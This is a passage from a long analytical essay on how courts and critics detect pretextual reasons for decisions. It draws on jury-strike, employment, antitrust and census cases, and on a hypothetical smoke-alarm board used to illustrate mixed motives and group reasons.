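Thomas, dissenting in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), thought the comparison was poor. Two of the white jurors worked at a bank in a small town, where they met Flowers's relatives as customers, as they did everyone else. By the defence's own count, Wright knew 19 defence witnesses, while one white juror knew 14 and the other two knew about six each. All three white jurors had ties to the victims' families, so the prosecution had good tactical reasons to want them on the jury and to avoid drawing attention to their connections.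 It had also accepted a Black man who knew Flowers's brother only as a customer, which suggests it was objecting to people who had worked with the family.

Thomas's argument about Wright, considered alone, is at least as good as the majority's. The majority conceded that striking her might have been permissible in a different context, and it relied on the comparison only in combination with the other evidence.

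### Explanations that change

Lanier's account of Hood also changed. Before the trial he told the judge that the son was "the only thing I was concerned about." At a later hearing he said that "the bottom line" was Hood's membership in the Church of Christ, whose members were reluctant to vote for a death sentence. The Supreme Court thought this shift suggested pretext.

Changes in the stated reason are informative because the real reason is already fixed when the decision is made, so an honest account describes something that no longer changes. Someone inventing a reason has to adjust it to meet the latest objection, or replace it when it fails. A change is therefore most suspicious when it comes just after someone has refuted the first version.

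Explanations can also differ between audiences. Lanier told the court that he had listed Garrett as "questionable" and decided to strike her only on the last morning, when another juror's departure left him with a spare strike. Years later, Foster's lawyers used Georgia's open records law to get the prosecution's file. It contained a handwritten list headed "definite NO's", with the names of all five qualified Black jurors at the top, including Garrett's. In *Reeves*, the manager gave Roger Reeves a narrower reason when he dismissed him than the company gave at trial.

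The justices acknowledged that Lanier might have misspoken at one of the two hearings about Hood. People also forget, shorten an explanation for the press, or add detail when someone asks for it. People who made a decision together may remember different parts of the discussion. None of this counts as a change of explanation if all the versions could be true. Hood's son and Hood's church could both have worried Lanier, but they could not both have been the main reason. Neither claim held up anyway. Hood had said at least four times that he could impose a death sentence, and Lanier was wrong to say that three other members of the church had been excused because they opposed the death penalty. One of them was excused because she was more than five months pregnant.

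### Departures from procedure

Organizations set up procedures partly so that the right people review a decision before it is made. Managers who already know what they want, or who fear what a review would find, have a motive to skip those procedures. A skipped step is therefore suspicious, especially if it would have involved someone likely to object.

In *Arlington Heights*, the village never asked its planner, the employee chiefly responsible for zoning, for an opinion on the project. The justices agreed that this was curious. But the challengers had not proved what part the planner usually played in such decisions, so it was unclear whether leaving him out was a departure from usual practice. To use a departure as evidence of pretext, a critic has to establish what the organization normally does, and its written rules may not accurately describe that. Honest people also improvise in emergencies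 and when they face unprecedented problems.

### Timing

The justices said they would have had "a far different case" if the village had always zoned the land for apartments and suddenly changed the rules when it heard about the integrated housing. They cited an earlier dispute in which a park board allegedly condemned a builder's land for a park after learning that the builder planned to sell homes there to both races. Hidden motives often have a trigger, so if the motive is real, one would expect the decision to follow the trigger closely.

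Unrelated events also happen close together, and *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) limits what timing can prove. Breeden, a Nevada school district employee, complained about a sexual remark at a meeting, filed discrimination charges in August 1995 and sued on April 1, 1997. Nine days later her supervisor told a union official that she was thinking of transferring Breeden, and the transfer went through in May.

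The nine-day gap was weak evidence because the district did not receive the lawsuit papers until April 11, the day after the supervisor's conversation, and Breeden did not dispute the supervisor's statement that she had not known about the suit. The supervisor did know about it by the time of the transfer in May, but she had been considering the move before she found out. The Supreme Court said that an employer's carrying on with an earlier plan is "no evidence whatever of causality." The only other possible cause was the charges of August 1995, and an interval of 20 months suggested no connection at all. The Court added that where courts accept timing alone as sufficient evidence of a link, they require it to be "very close", and it cited decisions in which three and four months were too long.

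Lower courts have applied this strictly. Pospis Law's *Title VII Retaliation Claim Properly Dismissed; Temporal Proximity Not Shown* (2025) quotes a ruling against a man who faced disciplinary charges 13 months after he complained to a state agency. He had no other facts to support his claim. According to *Timing Isn't Everything*, an article in the SMU Law Review, some courts stopped accepting even close timing by itself after a 2013 Supreme Court decision required employees to prove that retaliation was the decisive cause.

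When the timing of a decision looks suspicious, *Breeden* suggests asking whether the decision-makers knew of the earlier event and when they started to consider the decision. Neither can be determined from the date of the announcement. A company that announces a change a week after a big contract may have been discussing it for a year.

### Remarks and records

A remark made at the time can be the most direct evidence, because the speaker was not yet defending a decision. In *Foster*, the prosecution's copies of the jury list had Garrett's and Hood's names highlighted in green, with a key explaining that green "represents Blacks". A note about the Church of Christ recorded that the church took no stand on the death penalty and left the question to each member, then added, "NO. No Black Church."

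The state objected that nobody knew who had written some of these notes. The justices agreed that this reduced the notes' weight but refused to ignore them, because they were satisfied that someone in the prosecutor's office had written them all. A remark is weaker evidence if the speaker had no part in the decision. In the Arlington Heights case, the trial judge acknowledged that some of the residents who spoke against the townhouses might have been hostile to minorities, but he found no reason to attribute their motives to the village board. Private notes can also be brainstorming, jokes or one side of an argument, and someone who reads thousands of them will find a few that sound bad.

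Documents that an organization produces after a decision deserve less trust, because the people who write them know what they need to prove. Lanier's office prepared a statement for the court in which an investigator gave his views on the Black jurors. In the draft, he wrote that if it came down to "having to pick one of the black jurors", Garrett might be okay, but someone crossed that out before the office filed the statement.

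At the Supreme Court, the state offered a new explanation for the racial markings. It argued that *Batson* was only months old at the time of the trial, and that the prosecutors had kept careful notes on Black jurors so they could answer an accusation of bias. That could have been true, since organizations often keep records in case someone sues them. But the justices said the argument "reeks of afterthought," because the state had never mentioned it in nearly 30 years of litigation.

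Decision-makers can also manufacture a record before a decision. In *Flowers*, the justices suspected that the prosecution had asked Black jurors so many questions to "paper the record", since anyone who answers 29 questions will probably say something that could serve as a reason. They added that unequal questioning can have ordinary causes and does not prove discrimination by itself. The 2019 census ruling also depended largely on how officials had obtained the reason in their record.

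### Measures that do not fit their aim

A decision that does little to serve its stated purpose probably has another purpose. In *Arlington Heights*, the justices cited an earlier case from Lawton, Oklahoma, where the city refused to rezone a former school site for low-income housing. All the surrounding land already had the zoning the builders wanted, and the city's present and former planning directors both testified that there was no zoning reason to refuse. An appeals court upheld the finding that the city's motive was racial.

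People tend to investigate what they care about. The prosecution in *Flowers* said it was worried about Wright's connection to the defendant's father, but it never asked her individually how well they knew each other. It also cited the furniture store's lawsuit against her. The majority gave little weight to a 13-year-old debt that she had paid off, while Thomas thought it obvious why a person might resent the family that had sued her.

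Judges have to be careful when a rule fits its stated purpose poorly, because compromise and incompetence can also cause this. A rule that looks badly designed for one purpose may be a reasonable compromise among several. Poor fit is stronger evidence of pretext if the decision-makers knew of an alternative that would have served the stated purpose better and rejected it.

### Apple's 27 percent

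Apple's internal documents contained several of these signs in *Epic Games v. Apple*. In 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, ordered Apple to let app developers link to payment pages outside its App Store. Apple usually charged a commission of up to 30 percent on purchases inside apps and nothing on purchases elsewhere. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple introduced a 27 percent commission on purchases that customers made within seven days of following such a link. It also restricted how the links could look and showed customers a full-screen warning.

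Apple said the commission paid for the value developers got from its technology and services. It relied on a study of their worth by Analysis Group, an economics consultancy it had hired. Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, testified that Apple had not settled on the commission until January 16, 2024.

The judge doubted this account and ordered Apple to hand over its internal documents. In April 2025 she found the company in contempt of court. Apple had decided on the main parts of its plan, including the 27 percent, in July 2023, so the figure could not have come from the study. She rejected the study as an after-the-fact justification. Apple's staff had also worked out that developers' own payment costs would probably exceed the three percentage points they saved, which made the links nearly worthless. Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had argued against the commission, but chief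 executive Tim Cook sided with the finance team. The judge wrote that Apple "at every turn chose the most anticompetitive option" and that Roman had lied under oath. She banned all commissions on linked purchases and referred the matter to federal prosecutors.

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the finding of contempt but held that a permanent ban on any commission was too punitive. It sent the case back so that the judge could consider what Apple might fairly charge. Apple's stated reason, that it wanted payment for its technology, therefore had some merit, but it was not why Apple chose 27 percent. Companies often commission a study to check a number they have already chosen, which is honest if they say so, but Apple had presented its study as the basis for the number.

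The contempt finding depended on documents that Apple had not volunteered. In early 2024, an outside critic could have seen that the commission saved developers almost no money, but could not have known when Apple had chosen it.

### Weighing the signs together

Courts do not require any single sign to be decisive. In *Flowers*, the majority relied on four facts: the history of strikes, the strikes at the sixth trial, the unequal questions and the comparison with white jurors. It declined to say whether any one would have been enough alone. It also allowed that lawyers make mistakes in a hurried hearing, but it considered a series of false statements about Black jurors to be telling when combined with the other evidence.

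Likelihood ratios support this approach, within limits. As in the earlier example, a sign twice as common in pretextual decisions as in honest ones raises a 20 percent probability of pretext to only 33 percent. Four such signs multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to 80 percent, provided the signs are independent.

Two signs of pretext are independent if, among honest decisions, one does not make the other more likely, and the same is true among pretextual decisions. They can be independent even when both result from a pretext. For example, an organization might skip its usual procedure in 20 percent of honest decisions and 40 percent of pretextual ones, and keep poor records at the same rates. If the two signs are independent, both will appear in 4 percent of honest decisions and 16 percent of pretextual ones, so finding them together is four times as likely under a pretext.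 But if both come from haste, and whoever skips the procedure always keeps poor records too, then both appear in 20 percent of honest decisions and 40 percent of pretextual ones. Finding both is then only twice as likely under a pretext, the same as for the skipped procedure alone, so the poor records add no evidence.

One can ask whether a single innocent explanation would account for several signs at once. Thomas argued that in the sixth trial in *Flowers*, the prosecution struck Black jurors because they had closer ties to the defendant's family or for other good reasons. If he is right, that explains both the five strikes and many of the 145 questions, so those two facts together are weaker evidence than they seem. It does not explain why the prosecutor falsely said that Wright had worked with Flowers's sister. Nor does it explain the second trial, where the prosecutor gave nodding off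 as his reason for striking a Black juror and the judge found that reason false. Those facts need separate innocent explanations, so they strengthen the case for pretext more than another dozen questions would.

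## Honest mistakes, mixed motives and whose reason counts

Several people usually shape a company's decision. They may agree on what to do but have different reasons, and some may rely in good faith on colleagues who are misleading them.

Suppose a company that makes smoke alarms has publicly pledged to have an independent laboratory test every new model before it goes on sale, and never to cut the tests short to increase sales. The tests take months. The five board members vote unanimously to drop the pledge. Two of them want the revenue from new models sooner. Two others think the delay makes people less safe, because households keep older, less reliable alarms while they wait. The fifth accepts the safety argument because she read in a briefing that the laboratory had never found a serious fault. The finance team wrote the briefing. It wanted the pledge dropped to increase revenue, and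 it left out two serious faults that it knew the laboratory had found. The company then announces that it dropped the pledge to get safer alarms into homes.

Whether the announcement is a pretext depends on how one treats sincere mistakes, multiple reasons and the motives of people other than the decision-maker. Courts have developed rules for all three, but they often disagree with one another.

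### Sincere mistakes

In its strict form, the honest-belief rule protects any reason the employer sincerely held, however poor it was. A well-known example is *Kulumani v. Blue Cross Blue Shield Assoc* (2000), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Sam Kulumani, an accountant of Indian descent, worked for an association that processed Medicare claims. When the federal government cut the association's payment by about $1 million, managers had to choose people to lay off. The unit heads did not include Kulumani on their layoff list, but the director of human resources reviewed it and dismissed him in place of a colleague, Esther Peterson.

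Kulumani argued that this departure from the normal approach was suspicious. The judges agreed that it was unusual, but thought that checking managers' choices was part of the director's job. Peterson had also joined the association 20 years before Kulumani. The court defined a pretext as "a lie rather than an oddity or an error", so Kulumani needed evidence that the director had made up her stated reason, quality control.

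The same court, the Seventh Circuit, applied the rule in *Wilson v. AIM Specialty Health* in May 2026. Kellie Wilson, a Black business analyst, had waited eight years for a promotion while a white colleague rose quickly. Their supervisor had ranked the colleague among the weakest performers and Wilson lower still. The judges accepted that a jury might find the company's reasoning faulty. But sincerity is "the heart of the pretext inquiry", and Wilson had not challenged the company's sincerity in thinking her colleague the better candidate.

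Under the strict rule, an unreasonable explanation can still be evidence of a lie. The judges in Wilson's case cited an earlier case in which Wal-Mart said it had fired a man for "theft" after he ate a few taco chips from an open, apparently abandoned bag in the break room. A jury could doubt that this was the real reason he was fired.

Judges in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee apply a more demanding version of the rule, from the Sixth Circuit's *Smith v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998). James Smith, an electrician, had a sleeping disorder similar to narcolepsy, but his doctor wrote to Chrysler that he had narcolepsy. After a union representative mentioned that Smith had trouble staying awake on the drive home, the plant superintendent, Valerie Michael, looked through his file. She fired him for lying on two forms, one on which he had denied ever having narcolepsy and another on which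 he had denied "unusual tiredness or fatigue". Smith argued that if she had asked him or his doctors, she would have learned that both answers were true.

The judges held that an employer can rely on an honest belief only if it reasonably based that belief on specific facts it knew at the time. It must make "a reasonably informed and considered decision", though its investigation need not be perfect. Michael's belief about narcolepsy met this standard because it came from Smith's doctor and from what Smith himself had told the company's doctor. Her belief about tiredness did not, because she had simply assumed that people with narcolepsy are unusually tired. Chrysler pointed to a medical questionnaire in which Smith had described fighting sleep at the wheel, but Michael had not seen it when she fired him. Smith still lost, since he had not overcome the reason based on the other form. One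 of the three judges thought both of Michael's beliefs were reasonable, so judges can disagree about whether a belief meets this standard.

The two versions differ in how they treat a decision-maker who has talked himself into a convenient belief. A manager who wants a disabled worker gone might hear one complaint about her, find it convincing and look no further. By the time anyone questions him, he sincerely believes that she is careless. The strict rule protects him unless the belief is so far-fetched that a jury would doubt he holds it. Under the Sixth Circuit's version, he loses that protection if he ignored facts that anyone deciding carefully would have considered. He probably keeps it if he compiled a respectable file of evidence, even if he was biased in choosing what to include.

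This is a serious weakness because the rule can excuse motivated reasoning. The law forbids dismissing someone because of a disability, and the manager's prejudice caused the dismissal by making him believe the complaint. The strict rule also gives him an incentive not to investigate, since a convenient belief is easier to keep if he never tests it. Smith similarly argued that Chrysler had deliberately avoided learning the truth, which the judges described as "sticking its head in the sand".

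The case for the strict rule is that judges can seldom tell a prejudiced belief from an ordinary bad one, and that if they try, they will end up judging the quality of business decisions. The Seventh Circuit says it does not sit as a "super-personnel department". This concern is a good reason not to ask whether a manager reached the right conclusion, but a weaker reason not to ask whether he looked at the evidence he had.

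Neither version deals well with someone who works hard to deceive himself. One way to detect this is to compare how much evidence he demands for convenient and inconvenient conclusions. If a board wanted a year of study before adopting a safety test but dropped it after a four-page briefing, its sincerity counts for less.

The strict rule would protect the three members of the smoke-alarm board who believed the safety argument. Under the Sixth Circuit's version, the fifth member would have to explain why she read the finance team's briefing but never asked for the laboratory's reports. That version might still protect another of the three if he had heard the safety argument for years and read all the reports, but found the argument persuasive only after seeing a sales forecast. The two members who voted for revenue can't rely on an honest belief, because the announcement gives a reason that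 was not theirs.

### Decisions with several reasons

Judges usually test for pretext by assuming that either the employer's reason or the claimant's was the real one. When both were real, they need a different test. The Supreme Court developed one in the case of Doyle, an untenured schoolteacher. He had argued with a colleague, who slapped him, quarrelled with cafeteria staff about his portion of spaghetti, and made an obscene gesture to two girls. In February 1971 he also told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The school board decided not to renew his contract, and the superintendent's letter cited both the gesture and the call to the radio station.

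The trial judge found that the Constitution protected the call as free speech. Since the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, he ordered the board to take Doyle back. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). The judge's approach would have left Doyle better off than if he had kept quiet, since a teacher about to lose his job for bad behaviour could save it by saying something controversial. The Court held that Doyle had to prove that the call was a motivating factor. The board then had to prove that it would have let him go even without the call. Lawyers call this second proof a same-decision showing.

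The board *could* have let Doyle go for no reason, because he had no tenure. To show that these particular board members *would* have let him go, it might point to other teachers it had refused to renew for similar conduct.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference further in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). An accounting firm had put Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership on hold. Partners had complained about how she dealt with people, and the trial judge found some of the complaints legitimate. But some partners' comments, including one that she needed "a course at charm school", were based on stereotypes about women. Six justices agreed that once Hopkins had shown her sex played a sufficient part in the decision, the firm had to prove it would have made the same decision anyway.

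Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the six justices, warned that proving a decision "would have been justified" does not prove that it would have been made. The employer must show that a good reason that influenced it at the time would, by itself, have led it to the same decision. It cannot win by showing only that a good reason was one of several, since that is true of every mixed-motive case.

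The justices disagreed about what evidence could show this. Brennan expected employers to produce objective evidence in most cases. Justice Byron White thought the employer's credible testimony should be enough if its legitimate reason was strong. Brennan called it "baffling" to give special credence to an employer's testimony on this point after a court had rejected its denial of any illegitimate motive. His caution seems right, because people find it easy to say, and to believe, that they would have done the same thing for better reasons.

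Congress changed the rule for Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which lets an employee win by proving that a forbidden factor was one motive among others. If the employer proves it would have made the same decision without that factor, the employee cannot get damages, back pay or her job, but a court can still declare that the employer broke the law and make it pay her lawyers' fees.

In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend this approach to age discrimination, which a different statute covers. Jack Gross was 54 when his employer, an insurance group, reassigned him and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had supervised. The Court held that an employee in his position must prove that age was the "but-for" cause, meaning that the employer would not have acted without it. The burden of persuasion never shifts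 to the employer, even if the employee proves that age was a motive. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Court adopted the same standard for Title VII retaliation claims, in which employees say their employer punished them for complaining about discrimination.

Suppose an employer dismisses a worker partly because he missed his targets and partly for a reason the law forbids. If the evidence shows that the employer would have kept him without the forbidden reason, the worker wins under every test. The tests give different results if the evidence shows that the employer would have dismissed him anyway, or if it doesn't settle the question.

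| Rule | Who must prove what | If the employer would have dismissed him anyway | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech of public employees, since 1977 | Worker proves a forbidden motive; employer proves the same decision | Employer wins | Worker wins |
| Title VII discrimination, 1989 to 1991 | Worker proves a forbidden motive; employer proves the same decision | Employer wins | Worker wins |
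| Title VII discrimination, since 1991 | Worker proves a forbidden motive; employer can limit the remedies by proving the same decision | Worker wins, without damages or his job | Worker wins, with full remedies |
| Age discrimination since 2009, Title VII retaliation since 2013 | Worker proves that the forbidden reason was a but-for cause | Employer wins | Employer wins |

An employee who says her employer dismissed her because of her race and because she complained about racism may therefore have to meet two different standards in one trial.

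The last column matters because the evidence about what would have happened is often poor. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result in Hopkins's case, quoted a scholar's remark that answering such questions means estimating "facts that concededly never existed". She thought the employer should bear the risk of this uncertainty when it had created it by knowingly giving substantial weight to a forbidden consideration. This seems fair to me as a general principle, because whoever mixed the motives is also best placed to keep a record that separates them.

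On the smoke-alarm board, revenue is the unacceptable reason, because the company had promised that sales would never cut the tests short. It moved two of the five votes, so it was a motivating factor. The same-decision question is whether the board would have dropped the pledge without the revenue motive. The two members who believe the safety argument would still have voted to drop it, and they would have needed one more vote. Suppose that, based on questioning, each of the two revenue voters had a 30 percent chance of voting with them anyway, and the fifth member had a 50 percent chance if she had read an honest briefing. If the three decided independently, the chance that all of them would refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25 percent. There is therefore about a 75 percent chance that the board would have dropped the pledge anyway, although none of the three was more likely than not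 to vote for it.

But board members influence one another. If the revenue voters would have supported the change only when the fifth member did, the probability falls to 50 percent, and the same-decision showing narrowly fails.

A study written after the vote, proving that people had died because of the delay, would show only that the board could have dropped the pledge for safety reasons. Minutes from three years earlier would be more useful. If they show that the same members heard the same safety argument when the pledge cost the company nothing, and voted to keep it, the members probably would not have dropped it later without the revenue. The company could reply that the new alarms had improved since then, and the critic would have to check whether they had.

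### Motives that work through someone else

The people who wrote the fifth member's briefing were thinking about revenue, though she was not. American lawyers call this a "cat's paw" problem, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, then takes the chestnuts.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub, a hospital technician, was also an army reservist, and the jury heard evidence that two supervisors resented the time he spent on duty. One of them, Janice Mulally, asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". Mulally gave Staub a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. The other supervisor later told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had disobeyed the warning by leaving his desk without telling anyone. Staub said he had left a voicemail. Buck, who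 had nothing against reservists, read his file and fired him. When Staub complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck did not ask Mulally about it.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied wholly on the supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Scalia found both the hostile motive and the wrongful act in the supervisors' own conduct. He declined to combine Mulally's motive with Buck's action, and thought it "a considerable stretch" to say that prejudice motivated a decision when the person who made it knew nothing about the prejudice. An employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to get the employee dismissed or otherwise penalized, and the act is a close enough cause of that result to count in law. Otherwise an employer could protect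 itself by giving the power to dismiss to an isolated official who read only the files that prejudiced supervisors had written.

Scalia rejected the hospital's proposal for a fixed rule that an independent investigation clears the employer. If the investigation finds grounds unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, the employer is not liable, but a biased report can still be a cause if the investigator relies on it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas, would have held the employer liable only if the biased person was someone to whom it had in effect delegated the decision. On this view, an official who learns that a report may be tainted, investigates reasonably and finds nothing wrong still makes the decision herself, as a judge does even when a witness fools her.

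Alito's version rewards employers for investigating. Scalia's depends on whether the investigation removed the effect of the bias. That is harder to determine but closer to what people want to know about the decision, because an official can work conscientiously through a false file and still do what its author wanted.

The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019) describes a more extreme deception. Ms Jhuti reported wrongdoing during her trial period at Royal Mail. Her line manager responded by bullying her and creating a false record of poor performance, partly through emails. The company asked another employee to decide whether to dismiss her. Ms Jhuti was on sick leave with stress, anxiety and depression and could not present her side. The decision-maker believed the record and dismissed her for poor performance.

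British law makes a dismissal automatically unfair if whistleblowing was the only or main reason for it. In one case, an employment tribunal found that the reason was performance, because the manager who decided on the dismissal genuinely believed it was. According to New Law Journal (2019), the court had to decide whether to identify that manager or the employee's line manager with "the employer". The Supreme Court unanimously chose the line manager. Courts generally need to consider only the decision-maker's reason, but if someone above the employee in the hierarchy decides that she should be dismissed and hides the real reason behind an invented one, the hidden reason counts. The justices expected such cases to be uncommon.

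Both rulings limit what an honest belief can excuse. Buck and Royal Mail's decision-maker could each have honestly believed the reasons they gave, but their employers still had to answer for other people's motives. Several layers of approval do not solve this problem if every layer relies on the same false information. In Wilson's case, the Seventh Circuit gave weight to reviews of pay and promotions by managers above her supervisor, but Wilson had not disputed that her supervisor's ranking was honest.

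Neither ruling strictly covers the smoke-alarm company, because the finance team does not supervise the board and the American justices left open what happens when the biased person is only a co-worker. But the reasoning in both rulings fits well, since the finance team wanted the pledge gone for revenue, left out the faults to achieve that, and got the vote it wanted. On that reasoning, the fifth vote counts as one motivated by revenue, like two of the others, making three out of five. The result would be different if the fifth voter had asked the laboratory for its reports, learned about the two faults, and decided on other grounds that the delay was still too dangerous.

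### Whether a board can have a motive

Even someone who knows every member's reasons might doubt that the board itself had any. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this argument about legislatures in a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and which proposal wins can depend on the order of votes on the alternatives. Shepsle concluded that it makes little sense to look for a single intention behind the result.

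His argument is a good reply to anyone who claims to know "the real reason" for the smoke-alarm decision. It is weaker against the mixed-motive tests, because they do not require a single reason. O'Connor pointed out that the Court had already accepted, in the Arlington Heights zoning case, that a public body can rarely be shown to have had one "dominant" purpose. A critic can ask whether revenue was one of a company board's purposes, and how the board would have voted without it. A five-member board that keeps minutes is also easier to study than a legislature of several hundred.

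In a five-to-nothing vote, no single member's vote was necessary, so a test that removed one member's motive at a time would find that nobody's motive mattered. Brennan answered a similar puzzle in Hopkins's case by describing two forces that push an object, either of which would have moved it alone. Removing one makes no difference, but it would be absurd to say that neither caused the movement. The sensible test for the board is to remove the revenue motive from everyone it influenced, including the finance team, at the same time.

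The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more direct reply to Shepsle in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group can have its own beliefs and reasons if its procedures produce them and it acts on them consistently. These need not match the views of most members. Hopkins's firm shows how a procedure can make individual attitudes part of a group's decision. Its policy board asked all the partners for comments, relied heavily on them, and never disclaimed the stereotyped ones, some of which came from her supporters.

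The smoke-alarm board can illustrate how a group's reason can differ from its members' reasons. The safety argument has two premises: that the new alarms are much more reliable than the ones they replace, and that the laboratory adds little to the company's own tests. The two safety voters accept both. Suppose one revenue voter accepts only the reliability premise and the other only the laboratory premise. The fifth member, given an honest briefing, would accept only the reliability premise.

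If revenue were not a factor and the board voted directly on the pledge, it would keep the pledge by three votes to two. If it instead voted on each premise and bound itself to follow the results, it would accept the premise about reliability by four to one and the premise about the laboratory by three to two. It would then drop the pledge for a safety reason that only two members fully believed. Under List and Pettit's approach, this can be the board's own reason, provided that the board stands by it. For example, the board would have to reconsider if the laboratory later caught a dangerous fault that the company's own tests had missed.

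The actual board held one vote on the pledge and never voted on the premises, so its procedure gave it no collective reason of this kind. On these assumptions about its members, the board would have dropped the pledge only if both the revenue motive and the safety argument were present. Without the safety argument, only the two revenue voters would have wanted to drop it. The announcement is not a pretext in the narrow sense that Thorlin draws from the 2019 census ruling, because the stated reason played a significant part. It is still misleading because it leaves out the revenue motive, which was necessary to the decision and which the company had promised would play no part.

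## The 2019 census ruling on contrived reasons

In an employment case, a false reason matters because it may help prove discrimination, which is what the law forbids. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a cabinet secretary's decision because the reason he gave was not the real one, even though the decision was within his power and the evidence supported it. No court established what his real reason was.

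### How the Commerce Department found its reason

The Constitution requires a count of the U.S. population every ten years. The count determines how many House seats each state gets and affects its share of federal money. From 1820 to 1950, every census but one asked all households about citizenship. After that, only a sample of households got the question, and in 2010 the government moved it to a separate annual survey. The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, opposed asking everyone again because it expected some noncitizens to avoid the form, which would make the count less accurate.

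Wilbur Ross became Secretary of Commerce in early 2017 and began taking steps to restore the citizenship question about a week later. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted it, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". To provide one, the director sought a request for the question from another agency. He tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office, without success, and then asked staff whether Ross could act without a request. Commerce staff also suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The division showed no interest until Ross contacted the Attorney General himself.

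In December 2017 the Justice Department sent the Bureau a letter asking for the question. The department wrote that judges hearing claims that minority votes were diluted need to know how many voting-age citizens live in an area. The annual survey had large margins of error and no figures for individual census blocks. Much of the letter drew on material from Commerce staff and advisers. The Bureau thought it could meet the need better with records that other agencies already held. It offered to discuss this, but the Justice Department declined.

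Ross announced his decision in a memo in March 2018. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department had asked for better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

### How the trial court saw the emails

Eighteen states and several cities and immigrant groups sued. In June 2018 the government filed the administrative record, which included the December letter and the Bureau's analyses. The record was consistent with Ross's account.

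Soon afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, the government added to the record a second memo, in which Ross said he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the record must therefore be incomplete. Judge Jesse Furman ordered the government to complete it, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages, including emails about the search for an agency willing to request the question. Furman also allowed the plaintiffs to question officials under oath. He later ordered Ross to testify, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold, and Ross never testified.

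Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, sees the second memo as a sign that government lawyers can restrain officials who would otherwise mislead the public. A lawyer who would say nothing about a false press release may refuse to leave a false account uncorrected in court. Without the second memo, the plaintiffs would have had much weaker grounds for demanding the emails.

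After an eight-day trial, Furman ruled against the government in January 2019. His opinion is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (2019). He found that the voting-rights reason was a pretext, and that the completed official record proved this without any of the sworn testimony. He also found that the plaintiffs had not met their burden of proving that Ross meant to discriminate against immigrants, though he thought it impossible to know whether they could have done so by questioning Ross.

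A trial court in Maryland also found pretext in *Kravitz v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce*. The parties had coordinated discovery in the two sets of cases, so the second ruling is not independent confirmation of the first.

### Roberts's reasoning

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, which began with Ross's authority. Censuses have collected demographic information since 1790, and Roberts concluded that the Constitution allows Congress, and through it the Secretary, to ask about citizenship.

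He then considered whether the evidence supported the choice. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs challenges to federal agencies, a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained how the facts connect to its choice, not whether it made the best choice.

Both of Ross's main options had flaws. If the Bureau relied on existing records alone, it would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, using a model it had not yet built. If it asked everyone and filled the gaps from records, it would have to estimate citizenship for only 13.8 million, but about 500,000 people would answer wrongly and about 9.5 million answers would conflict with the records. The Bureau also predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1 percent, though it could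 not rule out other causes for the pattern behind that figure. Roberts and the four other conservative justices held that Ross could reasonably decide the better data were worth the risk. Justice Stephen Breyer and the three other liberal justices thought the evidence clearly weighed against adding the question. The Bureau had estimated that 630,000 more households would fail to respond, and had advised that the question would make the citizenship data worse.

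Roberts turned to pretext last and conceded several points to the government. He accepted that agencies have unstated reasons, and held that Furman had allowed discovery beyond the official record too early, though the 12,000 pages largely justified it afterwards. He also agreed that an agency head may take office with policy preferences, ask other agencies for support and have lawyers work out a legal basis for what he wants. He found no single step in Ross's process improper.

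Taken together, however, the steps did not fit the explanation. Nothing in the record suggested that Ross was thinking about voting rights when he started. His staff first approached agencies that do not enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department relied on Commerce's help to write its request, then turned down a chance to discuss other ways of getting the data it said it needed. Ross had presented the request as routine. Roberts wrote that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

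Looking for arguments to support a policy one already favours is normal, and Roberts did not object to it. Ross's mistake was misdescribing where the decision came from. If he had written that he wanted citizenship data for his own reasons and that it would also help enforce the Voting Rights Act, the emails would not have contradicted him.

The Court therefore rejected a reason it had just found adequate in the same opinion. Better data for voting-rights cases could justify the question, much as low attendance could justify closing the hospital's night clinic, but it was not why Ross acted. Roberts stressed that the Court was not holding the decision "substantively invalid". He also did not need to identify the actual reason, whereas Hicks had to in the halfway-house case. An agency has a legal duty to explain itself, so a contrived explanation itself violates the law.

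Roberts was the only justice whose vote depended on the finding of pretext. The four liberal justices joined that part of his opinion but would have rejected the citizenship question anyway, and the other four would have allowed it.

### The dissents

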